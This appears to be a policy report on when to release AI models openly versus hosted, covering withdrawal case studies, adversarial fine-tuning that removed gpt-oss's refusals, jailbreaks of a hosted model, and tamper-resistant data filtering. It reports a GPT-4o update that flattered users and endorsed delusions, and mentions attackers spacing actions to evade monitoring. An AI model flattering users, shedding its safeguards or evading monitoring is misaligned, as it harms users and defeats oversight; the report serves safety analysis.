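The calculation also uses the same p and H for both kinds of release, which probably makes open weights look safer than they are. Tse and colleagues point out that publication exposes a model to every kind of user at once, with no way to exclude some of them. Novices don't have to remove the safeguards themselves, because a professional team can do it and share the result. A hosted service, by contrast, can reduce harm while it is still running. If a filter halved H, the break-even probability with withdrawal after one month would rise from 19.5% to about 33%.

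Now suppose the developer puts the chance of danger at 0.5%. That is half the break-even probability for open weights, so publication seems justified. Its expected value is indeed positive:

(0.995 × 24) − (0.005 × 24 × 99) = +12.0

But the developer could host the model for a month first, and publish the weights only if no danger appears. If hosting brings the same monthly benefit and reveals any danger, the expected value is

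(0.995 × 24) − (0.005 × 1 × 99) = +23.4

If the model is safe, the two plans give the same result. If it is dangerous, the second plan limits the harm to one month instead of 24. That difference is worth 11.4, nearly as much as the whole expected value of publishing now. A developer that asks only whether publication does more good than harm will miss this difference, so it should also ask whether publishing now is better than publishing later.

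It is easy to compare the wrong numbers here. Suppose the developer cannot host the model and instead tests it in-house for a month, giving up that month's benefits but catching any danger. Traeger (2013), in *What's the Option?*, separates the values involved:

- The information is worth 11.4. Environmental economists call this the quasi-option value.
- Publishing now is worth 12.0, which might seem to settle the matter in favour of publication.
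- But a developer that waits has only postponed the 12.0. Even if it learned nothing, it could publish a month later and still get 11.5.

The right comparison is between 12.0 and 22.9 (11.4 + 11.5), so waiting is better by 10.9. Dixit and Pindyck's option value is this net gain, which already accounts for the loss from delay.

These calculations include everyone's gains and losses, but a company like the one in Buhai's theory counts only its own. If it kept all the benefits but bore a tenth of the harm, its break-even probability for publishing the weights would be 10% rather than 1%. Hosting for a month first would be worth 1.0 to it, instead of 11.4. A company could follow option theory correctly and still publish far too early for everyone else, which is a reason for someone other than the company to set the limit.

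### Dangers that hosting does not reveal

The example's most doubtful assumption is that a month of hosting reveals any danger the model poses. Users of a hosted service work with the safeguards in place and cannot retrain the model, so observing them reveals little about what a hostile group could do with the weights. The next table shows the results at p = 0.5% if hosting reveals only some dangers. It assumes that a missed danger does harm for the full 24 months, which slightly overstates the harm from dangers that begin only once the weights are public.

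| Share of dangers that hosting reveals | Value of hosting for a month, then publishing | Break-even probability for this plan |
|---|---|---|
| All | +23.4 | 19.5% |
| 90% | +22.2 | 6.8% |
| 50% | +17.7 | 1.9% |
| 10% | +13.1 | 1.1% |
| None | +12.0 | 1% |

The break-even probability drops quickly as the share of missed dangers rises, because one missed danger does as much harm as 24 that the developer catches after a month. If the developer misses half the dangers during a trial month of hosting, the trial justifies a limit less than twice as loose as the limit for immediate publication. The trial still adds 5.7 to the expected value, so it is a good reason to delay publication, though it does little to justify relaxing the limit for publication afterwards.

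*Pilot Early, Commit Late* (Tewari, 2026), a theoretical study from a venture investment firm, reaches a related conclusion about companies that buy AI systems. A pilot project is better than waiting only if what the company learns is worth more than the pilot costs and carries over to the full-scale system. A hosted trial is a similar pilot for open release. Its lessons carry over well for bugs and for misuse by ordinary customers, but poorly for misuse that requires altered weights. To learn about that kind of misuse, testers need to alter the weights themselves before release.

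Withdrawal helps less when the harm comes quickly. In the example so far, a dangerous model does 100 units of harm every month, which leaves time to notice. If it instead did all 2,400 units in a single catastrophe on the first day, withdrawal would prevent none of it, and the break-even probability for a hosted release would fall to about 1%, the same as for open weights.

Withdrawing a hosted model would stop an attacker who needed its help for many months, but not one who had already obtained a workable plan. It helps only if a warning comes before the harm is done. For abrupt and very severe harms, a hosted model should therefore face nearly the same limit as an open-weight one, unless its filters and monitoring make the harm less likely. A looser limit for hosted models suits harms that build up gradually and visibly, such as fraud or a rise in low-skilled hacking.

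### What withholding costs

Caution also causes irreversible losses. Sunstein (2008), in *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm*, observes that because time is linear, any loss is in a sense irreversible. If a developer waits until June to release a model that could have helped doctors in May, that month of help is permanently lost.

The example already includes these losses through B, and a higher B can reverse the answer. With B = 1, a month of in-house testing before publication is worthwhile if it catches more than about 4% of dangers. With B = 10, it has to catch about 92%. A month of hosting loses much less of the benefit, because people can already use the model. The loss of benefits is therefore a strong objection to keeping a useful model secret, but a weaker one to hosting it for a while.

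Open weights may also be more useful than a hosted service. Tse and colleagues give the example of places without a reliable internet connection. Suppose that open weights bring benefits of 2 a month and hosting brings 1, while p is still 0.5% and hosting still reveals any danger.

| Plan | Expected value |
|---|---|
| Publish the weights now | +36.0 |
| Host the model for all 24 months | +23.4 |
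| Host for one month, then publish if no danger appears | +46.3 |

Publishing the weights now is better than hosting the model permanently, so critics of closed models would be right to object to permanent withholding. But hosting the model for a month and then publishing the weights is better than either. Z.AI did something similar with GLM-5.3, according to Tse and colleagues. Vetted security partners evaluated the model first, then came wider access and a hosted service, and the company published the full weights after completing its safety evaluations.

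With these benefits, publishing the weights breaks even at a 2% chance of danger. But hosting the model for a month first is worth the lost benefits whenever the chance is above about 0.04%, or one in 2,250. Irreversibility makes the limit for immediate publication about 45 times stricter than the break-even limit. Below 0.04%, the developer should publish at once, which is consistent with Bengio and colleagues' conclusion about weak models.

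Supporters of open weights also argue that defenders need them. Security teams can adapt a downloaded model to their own systems, look for weaknesses and respond to attacks without depending on a few closed providers. This lowers the harm, H, in the calculation, and halving it would double the break-even probability for publication from 1% to 2%. Tse and colleagues caution that the net effect depends on whether defences spread faster than the model's abilities reach attackers. Developers can also give trusted defenders early access, which provides some of the protection before attackers have the weights, but this would not reach small organisations left off the list of trusted defenders.

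Researchers have a similar claim, because they need the weights to study how a model works internally. Publishing the weights lets many more people find flaws, but by then the developer can't withdraw the model. Their findings can still improve the next model or help people protect themselves. This research therefore belongs in B, as a benefit of openness, and doesn't reduce the value of waiting. But if vetted researchers get access before release, they help the developer discover a larger share of the dangers in time.

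The hardest objection to quantify is that closed access concentrates power. Tse and colleagues argue that open weights lower the barriers for new competitors and give more countries and communities a say in how AI develops. In the calculation, concentration reduces the monthly benefit of hosting. When hosted and open models are otherwise equally useful, at p = 0.5%, hosting for all 24 months loses its advantage over immediate publication once that reduction reaches about 0.48 a month. The reduction would have to be large, nearly half of the model's entire benefit, though it might be that large for a technology that much of the economy depends on.

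Hosting a model for a month without releasing its weights is unlikely to entrench a company, but years of exclusive control could. If that control became permanent, withholding the weights would also close off future choices, so the irreversibility effect would no longer automatically favour keeping them private.

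## What happened when released models were withdrawn?

A looser risk limit for hosted models makes sense only if developers can end the harm soon after it starts. In *Deployment corrections*, O'Brien, Ee and Williams (2023) used methods from cybersecurity to work out what a developer should be able to do when a released model turns out to be dangerous. They expected such cases because tests before release will miss some dangers, and because people keep finding ways to make a model more capable after release, for instance by connecting it to other software.

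They describe five kinds of correction:

- Restricting users, by blocking some of them or by serving only an approved list.
- Restricting how often people can use the model, such as the number of requests an hour.
- Restricting capabilities or features, for example by filtering answers or by ending customers' ability to fine-tune the model.
- Restricting uses, such as a ban on high-stakes applications or on letting the model operate other software.
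- Shutdown, which ranges from taking the model off the market to destroying it.

A developer can combine several responses to an incident. In one example from O'Brien and colleagues, somebody uses a model to design a dangerous pathogen. The developer keeps the model running for customers whose safety depends on it and moves everybody else to the previous version until it has fixed the problem. O'Brien and colleagues also distinguish containing an incident from fixing its cause. Closing the user's account might contain the incident, but if the user has already circulated the design, containment has failed, and a fix can only stop other people from misusing the model in the same way.

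O'Brien and colleagues mostly advise developers to prepare. A developer should decide in advance what evidence will trigger a correction, write a response plan, train staff to use it, and agree on backup systems with customers who could come to harm if the model were withdrawn. It should also decide who may shut a model down. They suggest considering something like Toyota's system, which let any production-line worker stop the line by pulling a cord. In one of their fictional cases, a security team leader shuts a model down while the chief executive is asleep. Some corrections may have to be automatic, because software can fail before people have time to meet. In 2012, a trading glitch cost Knight Capital $440 million in under an hour. However, staff learn to ignore alarms that go off too easily.

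Even companies that are prepared for a withdrawal have reasons to hesitate. Withdrawing a model breaks products that customers have built on it, may breach contracts, and sends business to competitors who might be less careful. A company may also doubt that withdrawal will achieve much if an open model is about to catch up. O'Brien and colleagues worry that developers under competitive pressure may play down risks before release and rely on corrections afterwards. A looser release limit for hosted models could make this worse, since it rewards a developer for being able to withdraw a model, whether or not it would do so.

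In the two early shutdowns that O'Brien and colleagues looked at, Microsoft pulled its chatbot Tay after 16 hours because of its toxic output, and Meta took Galactica, a model for scientific writing, offline after three days because it produced fabricated information. Neither had been available long enough for other products to depend on it. O'Brien and colleagues predicted that companies would become less willing to pull models as more customers came to rely on them.

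### The update that flattered users

OpenAI rolled out an update of GPT-4o to ChatGPT users over 24 and 25 April 2025. Neowin's *OpenAI rolls back GPT-4o update after backlash, explains what went wrong* (2025) put the number of active users at 500 million. The new version flattered people and encouraged their anger, doubts and impulsive plans. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* describes it as endorsing harmful and delusional statements.

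According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), staff watched usage and complaints for two days and by Sunday knew something was wrong. Late that night they removed much of the problem by changing the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday they started putting the previous version back. The rollback took about 24 hours because they wanted to avoid causing new faults. On Tuesday the chief executive, Sam Altman, announced that it was complete for free users and still under way for paying ones.

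An OpenAI update that made its model flatter users was close to the best case for withdrawal. OpenAI ran the model itself and still had the old version, and anyone who chatted with the new one for a few minutes could notice the fault. Even so, the first warnings came before release, when some of OpenAI's expert testers reported that the model's behaviour felt slightly off. The automated tests looked good, but none of those used to approve releases measured flattery. The small group of users who tried the update also liked it, so OpenAI released it, a decision it later called wrong.

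The trial with real users was misleading because OpenAI judged the model partly by whether users approved of it, after adding a training signal based on their thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which can favour agreeable answers. The previous section described a period of hosting as a way to discover dangers before publishing the weights, but this hosted trial missed a danger because the users exposed to it enjoyed it. A trial needs some measure of harm that doesn't depend on users being unhappy.

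OpenAI has since promised to let concerns about a model's behaviour block a launch, even when the ratings are good, and to test for flattery. The release harmed people who acted on the model's bad advice before the rollback, which could not undo their decisions. OpenAI did not estimate how many people this affected.

### GPT-4o disappears and comes back

Three months later OpenAI removed GPT-4o for commercial reasons. It launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 and took most of its older models out of ChatGPT as each account received the new one. Willison (2025) noted that there was no transition period. VentureBeat's *ChatGPT users dismayed as OpenAI pulls popular models GPT-4o, o3 and more* reported that developers kept access to the older models through OpenAI's API.

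Users protested immediately when OpenAI withdrew GPT-4o. Ticong (2025), in *OpenAI Reinstates GPT-4o Amid Subscription Cancellations*, describes a public question session with Altman that quickly filled with complaints. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* quotes a Reddit post with 10,000 upvotes from a user who credited GPT-4o with helping them through anxiety and depression. Altman promised on 8 August to bring the model back for subscribers, and by 12 August it was on the standard menu for all paying users. VentureBeat's *OpenAI brings GPT-4o back as a default for all paying ChatGPT users* adds that several other old models also returned, and that Altman promised "plenty of notice" before any future removal.

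OpenAI had no safety reason to keep the old model withdrawn, so its quick reversal is weak evidence of what a company would do with a model it believed to be dangerous. The reversal does support the prediction about dependence, and it shows a weakness in the advice to prepare backups. OpenAI had its newest and strongest model as a backup, but many people still wanted the old one because they were attached to its personality, which the more capable replacement didn't have.

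Promising users notice before a withdrawal can also conflict with safety. A few months' warning helps everybody and is little trouble for the company when the product is harmless, but each day of notice for a dangerous model is another day of exposure. Users who have come to expect notice will be angrier when a company has to skip it, so the company should say beforehand that emergencies are an exception. O'Brien and colleagues recommend putting such exceptions into contracts.

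### The suspension of Fable 5 and Mythos 5

The largest withdrawal so far followed a US government order. On Tuesday 9 June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, which share one underlying model. Fable 5 was for the public and had heavy safeguards, while Mythos 5 had fewer and went only to trusted partners who use it to defend computer systems. At 5:21 p.m. that Friday, Anthropic received a letter from the US Commerce Department barring it from giving any foreign national, including its own employees, access to either model, inside or outside the United States. A US official confirmed to Bloomberg Government that the department had sent the letter (*Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order*, 2026).

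Anthropic disabled both models for everyone within hours but kept its other models available. According to its *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), the order took effect at once and the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time. An order about foreigners therefore cut off Americans too. Restricting users is the first correction that O'Brien and colleagues list, and it only works if the developer can tell users apart.

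The Commerce Department used an "is-informed" letter, which lets it privately tell a single company that a particular export now needs a licence. Such letters take effect immediately and without public consultation, and the department had used them before to block sales of advanced chips to China (Rozenshtein, *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, 2026). Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) identifies two legal grounds in the letter. One is a power in the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 to put interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. The other is a rule against exports that might serve the military intelligence of certain countries, including China and Russia.

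It is doubtful that either ground covers the case, because answering a question from a user abroad may not count as an export. The user receives text, and the weights stay where they are. The law firm Mayer Brown points to three official opinions, from 2009, 2011 and 2014, in which the Commerce Department treated remote use of cloud software as outside export control. Congress has been considering a bill to extend the law to remote access, which suggests that the law does not already cover it. Mayer Brown also found no precedent for applying the military-intelligence rule, which names specific countries, to all foreigners.

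Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* rejects an argument the government could make, that access to a model is as good as having its weights because access allows distillation. The rules on releasing technology to foreigners within the United States exempt the machine-readable form of a program, even though a determined engineer can work back from it to the original code. By the same reasoning, the possibility of copying a model shouldn't make access to it a controlled release. Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside.

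The administration and Anthropic gave accounts that are hard to reconcile. David Sacks, the White House's former AI lead, said that a partner trusted by both sides had shown a way past Fable's safeguards that could make a cyber weapon work. According to Rozenshtein's summary of Sacks's account, the administration asked Anthropic to fix the flaw or pull the model, and turned to export controls only when Anthropic refused.

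Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), published on the evening of the order, says the government had offered only spoken evidence of a narrow technique, which amounted to asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. According to the statement, the flaws it found were minor and already known. On 30 June, Anthropic identified the source as a report by Amazon researchers and added that in one case Fable 5 had also written code demonstrating how to exploit a flaw. Anthropic gave the same task to eight other models, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, and all of them produced the same demonstration.

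That test is the most specific evidence either side has offered, and it counts against the idea that this finding was an emergency. But it comes from the company with the most to gain from that conclusion, and it covers only what the Amazon researchers had already extracted, so it can't rule out that someone would have pushed the technique further. Most of Commerce's reasoning is not public. Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee in July that the order "wasn't based on a phone call" and rested on the department's evaluation of the risk. S&P Global (2026) reports that he also confirmed that no other agency had reviewed it, and that he didn't think such a review was necessary.

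The models came back in stages. On 26 June a second letter exempted certain trusted partners, their foreign employees and Anthropic's foreign employees from the licence requirement for Mythos 5. About 100 organisations regained access this way, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). In effect, the government had drawn up the kind of approved list that O'Brien and colleagues recommend preparing beforehand. Commerce lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 was available worldwide again the next day, after an absence of about 18 days. In a letter that Engadget cites from the *Financial Times*, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick wrote that Anthropic had agreed to detect and address security risks proactively.

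Anthropic had meanwhile trained a new filter that, by its own figures, blocks the reported technique more than 99% of the time. Blocked requests go to an older model instead. Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to new models and their safeguards, quick notice of serious bypasses, and staff and computing power for joint research. Some of this continued existing work, so it is hard to tell how much of it resulted from the suspension. Anthropic reported that government testers thought both the old and new safeguards were extraordinarily strong. If the testers did think this of the old safeguards, the case for the shutdown is weaker, but only Anthropic has reported their opinion.

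Anthropic accepts that a government should be able to block unsafe releases, but it objected to the standard applied. It thinks no developer can currently make a model impossible to trick, so no frontier model could stay on the market if one narrow bypass were enough for a recall. Raffi Krikorian, Mozilla's chief technology officer, complained that the government had published no threshold or technical finding and had left no way to contest the order. He also said the shutdown hurt defenders. He writes in *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer* that the Firefox team had fixed, in a single release, 271 bugs found by an earlier Mythos model, and that more than 80 security leaders called the shutdown reckless. He concedes that an export control can gain time. In Congress, Democrats and at least one Republican questioned whether private letters to individual companies were a good substitute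 for general rules.

Customers lost the model without warning, and since its return the new filter has stopped more harmless programming requests than the old one did. The 18-day withdrawal improved safety only if somebody would otherwise have used the flaw for an attack in that time, and nobody has shown whether anyone would have. Anthropic could perhaps have trained the same filter while the model stayed online, and according to Sacks it had the chance to do so and declined.

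The dispute led to a proposal for a withdrawal threshold, the counterpart of the limits on release. Anthropic, Amazon, Microsoft, Google and other partners are drafting a scale for the severity of a bypass. The draft has four criteria: how much more the bypass lets an attacker do than existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much effort it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. With such a scale, both sides might have been able to tell in June whether they were arguing about a minor flaw or a grave one. The scale would still need an agreed score at which a model is withdrawn.

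### When other people hold the weights

None of these corrections works on copies the developer doesn't control, which is why O'Brien and colleagues exclude open models from their framework. The best-known example is LLaMA, a family of language models that Meta announced in February 2023. Meta offered the weights to researchers who applied for them, but about a week later somebody put them on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, and posted the link on the forum 4chan. Meta sent takedown requests to websites that hosted or linked to copies, but BitTorrent passes files directly between users' computers, so there was no central copy to delete. Within weeks hobbyists were running the smaller versions on laptops. That July Meta published the successor, Llama 2, for almost anyone to download.

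Meta closed Galactica's public demonstration but left the weights available, so the shutdown put off only casual users. Galactica was therefore not a withdrawn model, though the headlines make it natural to count it as one.

A leak of one company's model can also make another company's hosted model less safe. O'Brien and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose filters have worked well for six months. Then another firm's weights leak, and attackers use the leaked model to develop tricks that get past the filters faster than the company can patch them. The company has to withdraw its model, and then uses its own copy of the leaked model to train better defences. The scenario suggests that the safety of a hosted service depends partly on what other developers release or leak.

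Cloud companies may provide a partial substitute for recall, because most people who run large models at scale rent hardware from them. In an appendix that draws on unpublished work by Lennart Heim, O'Brien and colleagues suggest that these companies could help trace a harmful deployment to the customer behind it and shut it down. This could work against an operation that rents thousands of chips but not against a small model on a private machine, and it becomes less effective as the hardware needed for a given ability gets cheaper.

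### How quickly withdrawal worked

The three hosted cases and the LLaMA leak compare as follows.

| Case | Release to decision | Decision to completion | What people could use afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flattering GPT-4o update | About 3 days | About 2 days, with a partial patch the first night | The previous version |
| Removal of GPT-4o | No danger involved | Immediate for each account | GPT-5, then GPT-4o again for paying users within 5 days |
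| Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | 3 days | Hours | Older models, then both again after about 18 days |
| LLaMA leak | Takedown requests within weeks | Never | The leaked copies |

These times are much shorter than the month that the previous section used as its best case for hosting. With five days of exposure, as in the GPT-4o update, the break-even probability of danger in that calculation would rise from 19.5% to about 59%, compared with 1% for open weights. It would be a mistake to base a limit on that figure, because hundreds of millions of people could notice the flattery, and skilled researchers were looking for flaws in Fable 5. A group quietly using a model to plan an attack would not be detected in either of these ways. O'Brien and colleagues warn that patient attackers can space out their actions so that no single one looks alarming, and that the volume of data may overwhelm monitoring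 teams.

The cases are also a skewed sample, because we know only about problems that somebody noticed and made public. Two American companies made all three hosted withdrawals and supplied most of the details. There is no evidence that any of the three stopped a serious attack, so they show how quickly a hosted model can be withdrawn but very little about how much harm withdrawal prevents. A developer can reasonably plan on days of exposure for faults that ordinary users or outside testers can see. There is no such record for covert misuse, so the risk calculation should assume a much longer exposure, perhaps the model's whole life.

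The ability to withdraw a model quickly is also of limited use when nobody has settled who decides to withdraw it. O'Brien and colleagues want each developer to name the people who may order a shutdown, but they had mainly internal company decisions in mind. In June 2026 Anthropic thought its model was safe enough, but the government disagreed and prevailed by using a power that may not cover the case. Kessler told Congress that developers now know his bureau has "tools at our disposal" if they don't cooperate voluntarily. A developer that accepts more risk at release because it can withdraw the model later is therefore relying on a decision that may not be its own. The government could order a withdrawal too readily, as Anthropic believes it did in June, or fail to order one when it should.

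## Which worst cases should a model be tested against before release?

If covert misuse may go unnoticed for as long as a model is in use, its developer has to find as much of the danger as possible before release. The tests should depend on what an attacker will have access to. Someone attacking a hosted model has to get past its refusals, filters and monitoring, so testers can try to extract harmful help through the service, as a customer would. Someone who downloads the weights can run the model without the service's filters and monitoring, and can retrain it. Tse and colleagues therefore want developers to judge an open-weight model by the most that a well-resourced group could get it to do through fine-tuning.

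Developers have usually done much less. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that developers of earlier open-weight models reported how often the published version refused unsafe requests. A high refusal rate provides little assurance, because anyone can train the model to stop refusing.

### OpenAI's attempt to make gpt-oss dangerous

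Before OpenAI published gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, Wallace and colleagues at the company tested what an attacker could make it do. They further trained a nearly finished version to be as capable as possible in biology and hacking. They assumed the attacker had machine-learning expertise, good training software, the ability to gather specialist data and at least a million dollars to spend on computing, but could not have built a comparable model from scratch. They left out AI self-improvement, the third danger that OpenAI tracks, because they thought the model was far below a worrying level.

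The extra training reduced refusals of unsafe requests to nearly zero without harming the model's general abilities. The team then trained one version on biology tasks with a web browser and another on 264 puzzles from hacking competitions.

The comparison model was o3, then one of OpenAI's leading hosted models. The biology comparison also included three open-weight models, DeepSeek R1-0528, Kimi K2 and Qwen3 Thinking. OpenAI had already judged o3 to be below its "High" capability level. In biology, a model at that level gives novices meaningful help in creating known threats.

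| Test | How the fine-tuned gpt-oss did |
|---|---|
| Unwritten laboratory know-how | One point above o3, about level with Kimi K2 |
| Finding errors in published lab protocols | Below o3 and human experts, slightly above DeepSeek R1 |
| Written questions on the stages of a biological threat | Above the expert baseline but below o3, about level with the open-weight models |
| Troubleshooting unpublished lab protocols | Below o3, clearly above the open-weight models |
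| Four biology tests run with the non-profit SecureBio | About level with o3, 3 to 5 points above DeepSeek R1 |
| Professional-level hacking puzzles | Below o3, with a gain from fine-tuning too small to distinguish from noise |
| Attacks on simulated computer networks | No success without hints, for any model |

Most of the improvement in biology came from ending the refusals and from better use of the browser. Neither helped with hacking, because the original model had never refused those tasks and browsing rarely turned up anything useful. The model failed mostly because of general mistakes, such as misjudging time limits or giving up on promising approaches. Wallace and colleagues estimated that it would need 367 tries at each professional puzzle to solve three quarters of them. An attacker searching a private copy of the code could make that many attempts, but one trying to stay hidden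 on a live system probably couldn't.

OpenAI researchers concluded that releasing gpt-oss might slightly increase the biological danger from open-weight models but would not significantly advance the frontier. OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and found that even the fine-tuned model did not reach the "High" capability threshold in biology or cybersecurity.

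The conclusion about added danger is fairly robust in one respect. Wallace and colleagues did not fine-tune the rival open-weight models, so they underestimated what attackers could already do with those models and probably overstated what gpt-oss added. The conclusion about absolute danger is weaker. The team admits that its training data was small and contained no real, undiscovered software flaws, that its tools were simple, and that it did not try to restore the biology text OpenAI had left out of the original training. Irreversibility was a factor in the team's decisions to fine-tune gpt-oss and to give added harm more weight, but the team still measured the model against the same High level that OpenAI uses for hosted models, rather than a lower one.

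There is little published criticism of the study itself. Casper and colleagues come closest, with three complaints about the whole field: researchers have no standard procedure for such tests, small choices in the set-up affect the results, and most work covers fine-tuning although there are other ways to alter a model. OpenAI sensibly kept the altered weights and most details of the training private, but outsiders therefore can't check whether a stronger attempt would have succeeded.

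These results describe the models of August 2025, and there seems to be no published test of a 2026 open-weight model in altered form. In early 2026, Casper and colleagues knew of no other frontier open-weight model whose developer had reported adversarial fine-tuning before release. In *Security Stress Test*, Struppek, McIntyre and Pelrine (2026) attacked DeepSeek-V4-Pro through its hosted service and got past its safeguards 98 to 100% of the time, in one case with a trick already public for the previous version. They did not alter the weights, so their results don't show how much more dangerous a hostile team could make the model by training it.

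### Which attacker to imagine

Every worst-case test assumes something about the attacker, often without saying so. Ziosi and colleagues find that most organisations do not systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. Tse and colleagues propose four groups for open-weight models:

- Ordinary users run the model as they find it and rely on tricks and tools that others have shared.
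- Skilled developers can alter a model on a single server with public software.
- Professional teams can retrain the whole model and build other software around it.
- Well-resourced actors have their own data, and money and computing power comparable to the developer's.

One professional team can share its altered copy of a model with every ordinary user, so testing for each group separately and weighting the results by group size would understate the risk. Such sharing already happens. Casper and colleagues report that people have altered thousands of open-weight text models to disable their safeguards, and that altered image models have become the most common tools for making synthetic child sexual abuse material.

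Suppose 200 teams could strip a certain model's safeguards, and each has a 1% chance of doing so and sharing the copy. The chance that at least one does is 1 − 0.99²⁰⁰, or about 87%. A developer should therefore assume that an altered copy of a capable model will circulate, even if almost none of the people able to make and share one would do so.

However, a shared copy doesn't make its users professionals. Zhang describes attackers by six attributes: technical sophistication, prior knowledge of the field, organisation, operational infrastructure, money and time. A downloaded copy supplies much of the technical sophistication and perhaps some of the prior knowledge, but not a laboratory, reliable accomplices or the patience to work for two years. Very large models also need hardware that ordinary users lack, though somebody could run an altered copy and sell access to it.

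The worst case to test is therefore a model altered by experts and used by non-experts. The gpt-oss study tested an expert-altered model, but it scored the model on benchmarks, most of them harmless stand-ins for dangerous tasks, and did not measure how much it helped novices. Zhang wants testers to write down all six attributes before they start, much as medical researchers register the plan of a trial, so that nobody can redefine the attacker after seeing the results.

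### Safeguards that survive publication

Some safeguards are part of the weights, so they travel with the model. If they withstood retraining, an open-weight model could be safer than the worst-case tests suggest. Safeguards that developers add late in training do not hold up well. Their inventors often report that they survive thousands of examples of hostile fine-tuning, but Casper and colleagues find that when other teams attack them, the best last for only several hundred steps. (In each step, the training software adjusts the weights once, using a small batch of examples.)

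A more promising idea is to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model from the start. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025; this is Kyle O'Brien, not the O'Brien who wrote about deployment corrections) tested this by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion weights. They searched the training documents for terms associated with biological threats. The strictest filter dropped every document with at least two such terms, about 8% of the total. A gentler version used a small classifier to recheck some of the flagged documents and restore the harmless ones. The filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training.

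The filtered models did much worse on questions related to biological threats, scoring no better than chance in one format, and the researchers saw no loss of ability in unrelated subjects. The filtered models also resisted up to 10,000 steps of further training on about 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of relevant biology text, over ten times as much as the late-stage safeguards withstood.

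That is a large relative improvement on a very low base. The 300 million tokens are about 1/1,800 of the text originally used to train the models. Maiwald, McNeill and colleagues (2026), in *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models*, estimate that an attacker who already had suitable text could undo the filtering for less than $100. The attacker in OpenAI's study had at least 10,000 times as much to spend.

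O'Brien and colleagues accept that computing is cheap, but think the main obstacle may be getting the text to retrain a model on. The public collection they used cost more than $200,000 to make, including its test questions, and contains only fairly harmless substitutes for dangerous material. Their view is plausible, but nobody has measured how much good data an attacker would need. The difficulty of getting the text would also hinder only the first team, since the next can download the retrained copy.

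A filtered model can still use dangerous information supplied to it, for example through a search tool. O'Brien and colleagues found that a late-stage safeguard helped with this, but no combination of defences withstood retraining and supplied information together. Filtering also seems to work for specialised knowledge but not for general tendencies such as toxic language, which a model can pick up from almost anywhere. The study tested small models, mostly on multiple-choice questions.

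OpenAI tried a milder version when training gpt-oss, roughly halving the amount of text from several biology sources. The model still did about as well in biology as o4-mini, a hosted model of similar general ability that had no such reduction. This result doesn't contradict *Deep Ignorance*, because halving the text is far from removing it, but it suggests that a developer can't claim that a filter does much without testing it.

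In work from late 2026, Maiwald and colleagues, several of them at the UK's AI Security Institute, removed viral proteins from the training data of models that predict the properties of proteins. The larger the model, the more this filtering reduced its performance on viruses, and the more it cost to restore that performance. But even for the largest model, with 3 billion weights, restoring it cost only about $80. Developers usually publish the weights of such models, so the finding matters for more than chatbots.

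*Removing Information Content Does Not Certify Tamper Resistance in Open-Weight Models* (2026) questions why filtering works. In one comparison on the *Deep Ignorance* models, the filtered model's advantage could disappear or reverse after a change that took little compute and left each model's answers unchanged. The result covers one kind of attack with a limited budget, but it suggests that some of the measured resistance may come from how the weights happen to be stored rather than from missing knowledge.

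More encouragingly, Glarou and Jaggi (2026), in *DETER*, suppressed medical knowledge during training as well as filtering out medical text. For a model with 1 billion weights, an attacker then needed over 20 times as much medical text to catch up with an unfiltered model as after filtering alone. If the same factor applied to the $100 estimate, the cost would rise to about $2,000, which might deter a hobbyist but not a professional team. Applying the same factor is a big assumption, because the models and subjects differ.

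Lasting safeguards could still lower risk by reducing the number of teams that can remove them. If they cut the 200 teams in the earlier example to 20, the chance that somebody shares an altered copy would fall from 87% to about 18%. Current evidence doesn't support a reduction that large among teams that have the right data. A developer should assume that a filter only delays these teams, and should run its worst-case tests on the filtered model after retraining.

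### When switching off a hosted model is not enough

A developer of a hosted model can plan to withdraw it if something goes wrong, and should test the model against the cases in which that plan would fail.

Theft of the weights is the simplest worst case. A thief can do whatever a downloader can, so the tests for an open-weight model apply, weighted by the chance of theft. In the earlier calculation, a hosted model that the developer could withdraw within a month broke even at a 19.5% probability of danger, compared with 1% for open weights. If there is a one-in-twenty chance that a dangerous model's weights are stolen and cause harm at the same rate for all 24 months, the average exposure rises from 1 month to 2.15 months and the break-even probability falls to about 10%. A developer that relies on withdrawal therefore needs to have its security tested as thoroughly as its model.

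Harm may also be complete before anyone notices. To test for this, testers would have to measure how long a skilled attacker needs to get a usable plan out of the service, and how long the monitoring staff take to spot the attempt when nobody has warned them. If the attacker needs two days and the staff need five, withdrawing the model comes too late to stop that attacker. AI agents that act on their own can do damage even sooner, as some did in 2026 while their developers were still testing them.

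A way past the safeguards can become public and reach thousands of users at once, as the old trick that worked on DeepSeek-V4-Pro could have done. Closing accounts one at a time can't contain it, and until a patch works, the service is roughly as dangerous as a model with no safeguards. In the section on setting limits, a filter that denied help to nine attackers in ten allowed the model to give ten times as much help to the tenth. If a public bypass made that filter useless for half of the model's life, the filter would stop only 45% of attempts on average, and the model could give only 1.8 times as much help instead of ten. Testers can prepare for this by measuring the hosted model with its refusals removed.

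The last case is a model that customers depend on so heavily that its developer may hesitate to switch it off. A trial shutdown, with customers moved to the backup for a day, would show which of them couldn't cope. The backup also needs its own safety tests, because rolling back to an earlier version doesn't remove a dangerous ability which that version shares, even if fewer people had noticed it there.

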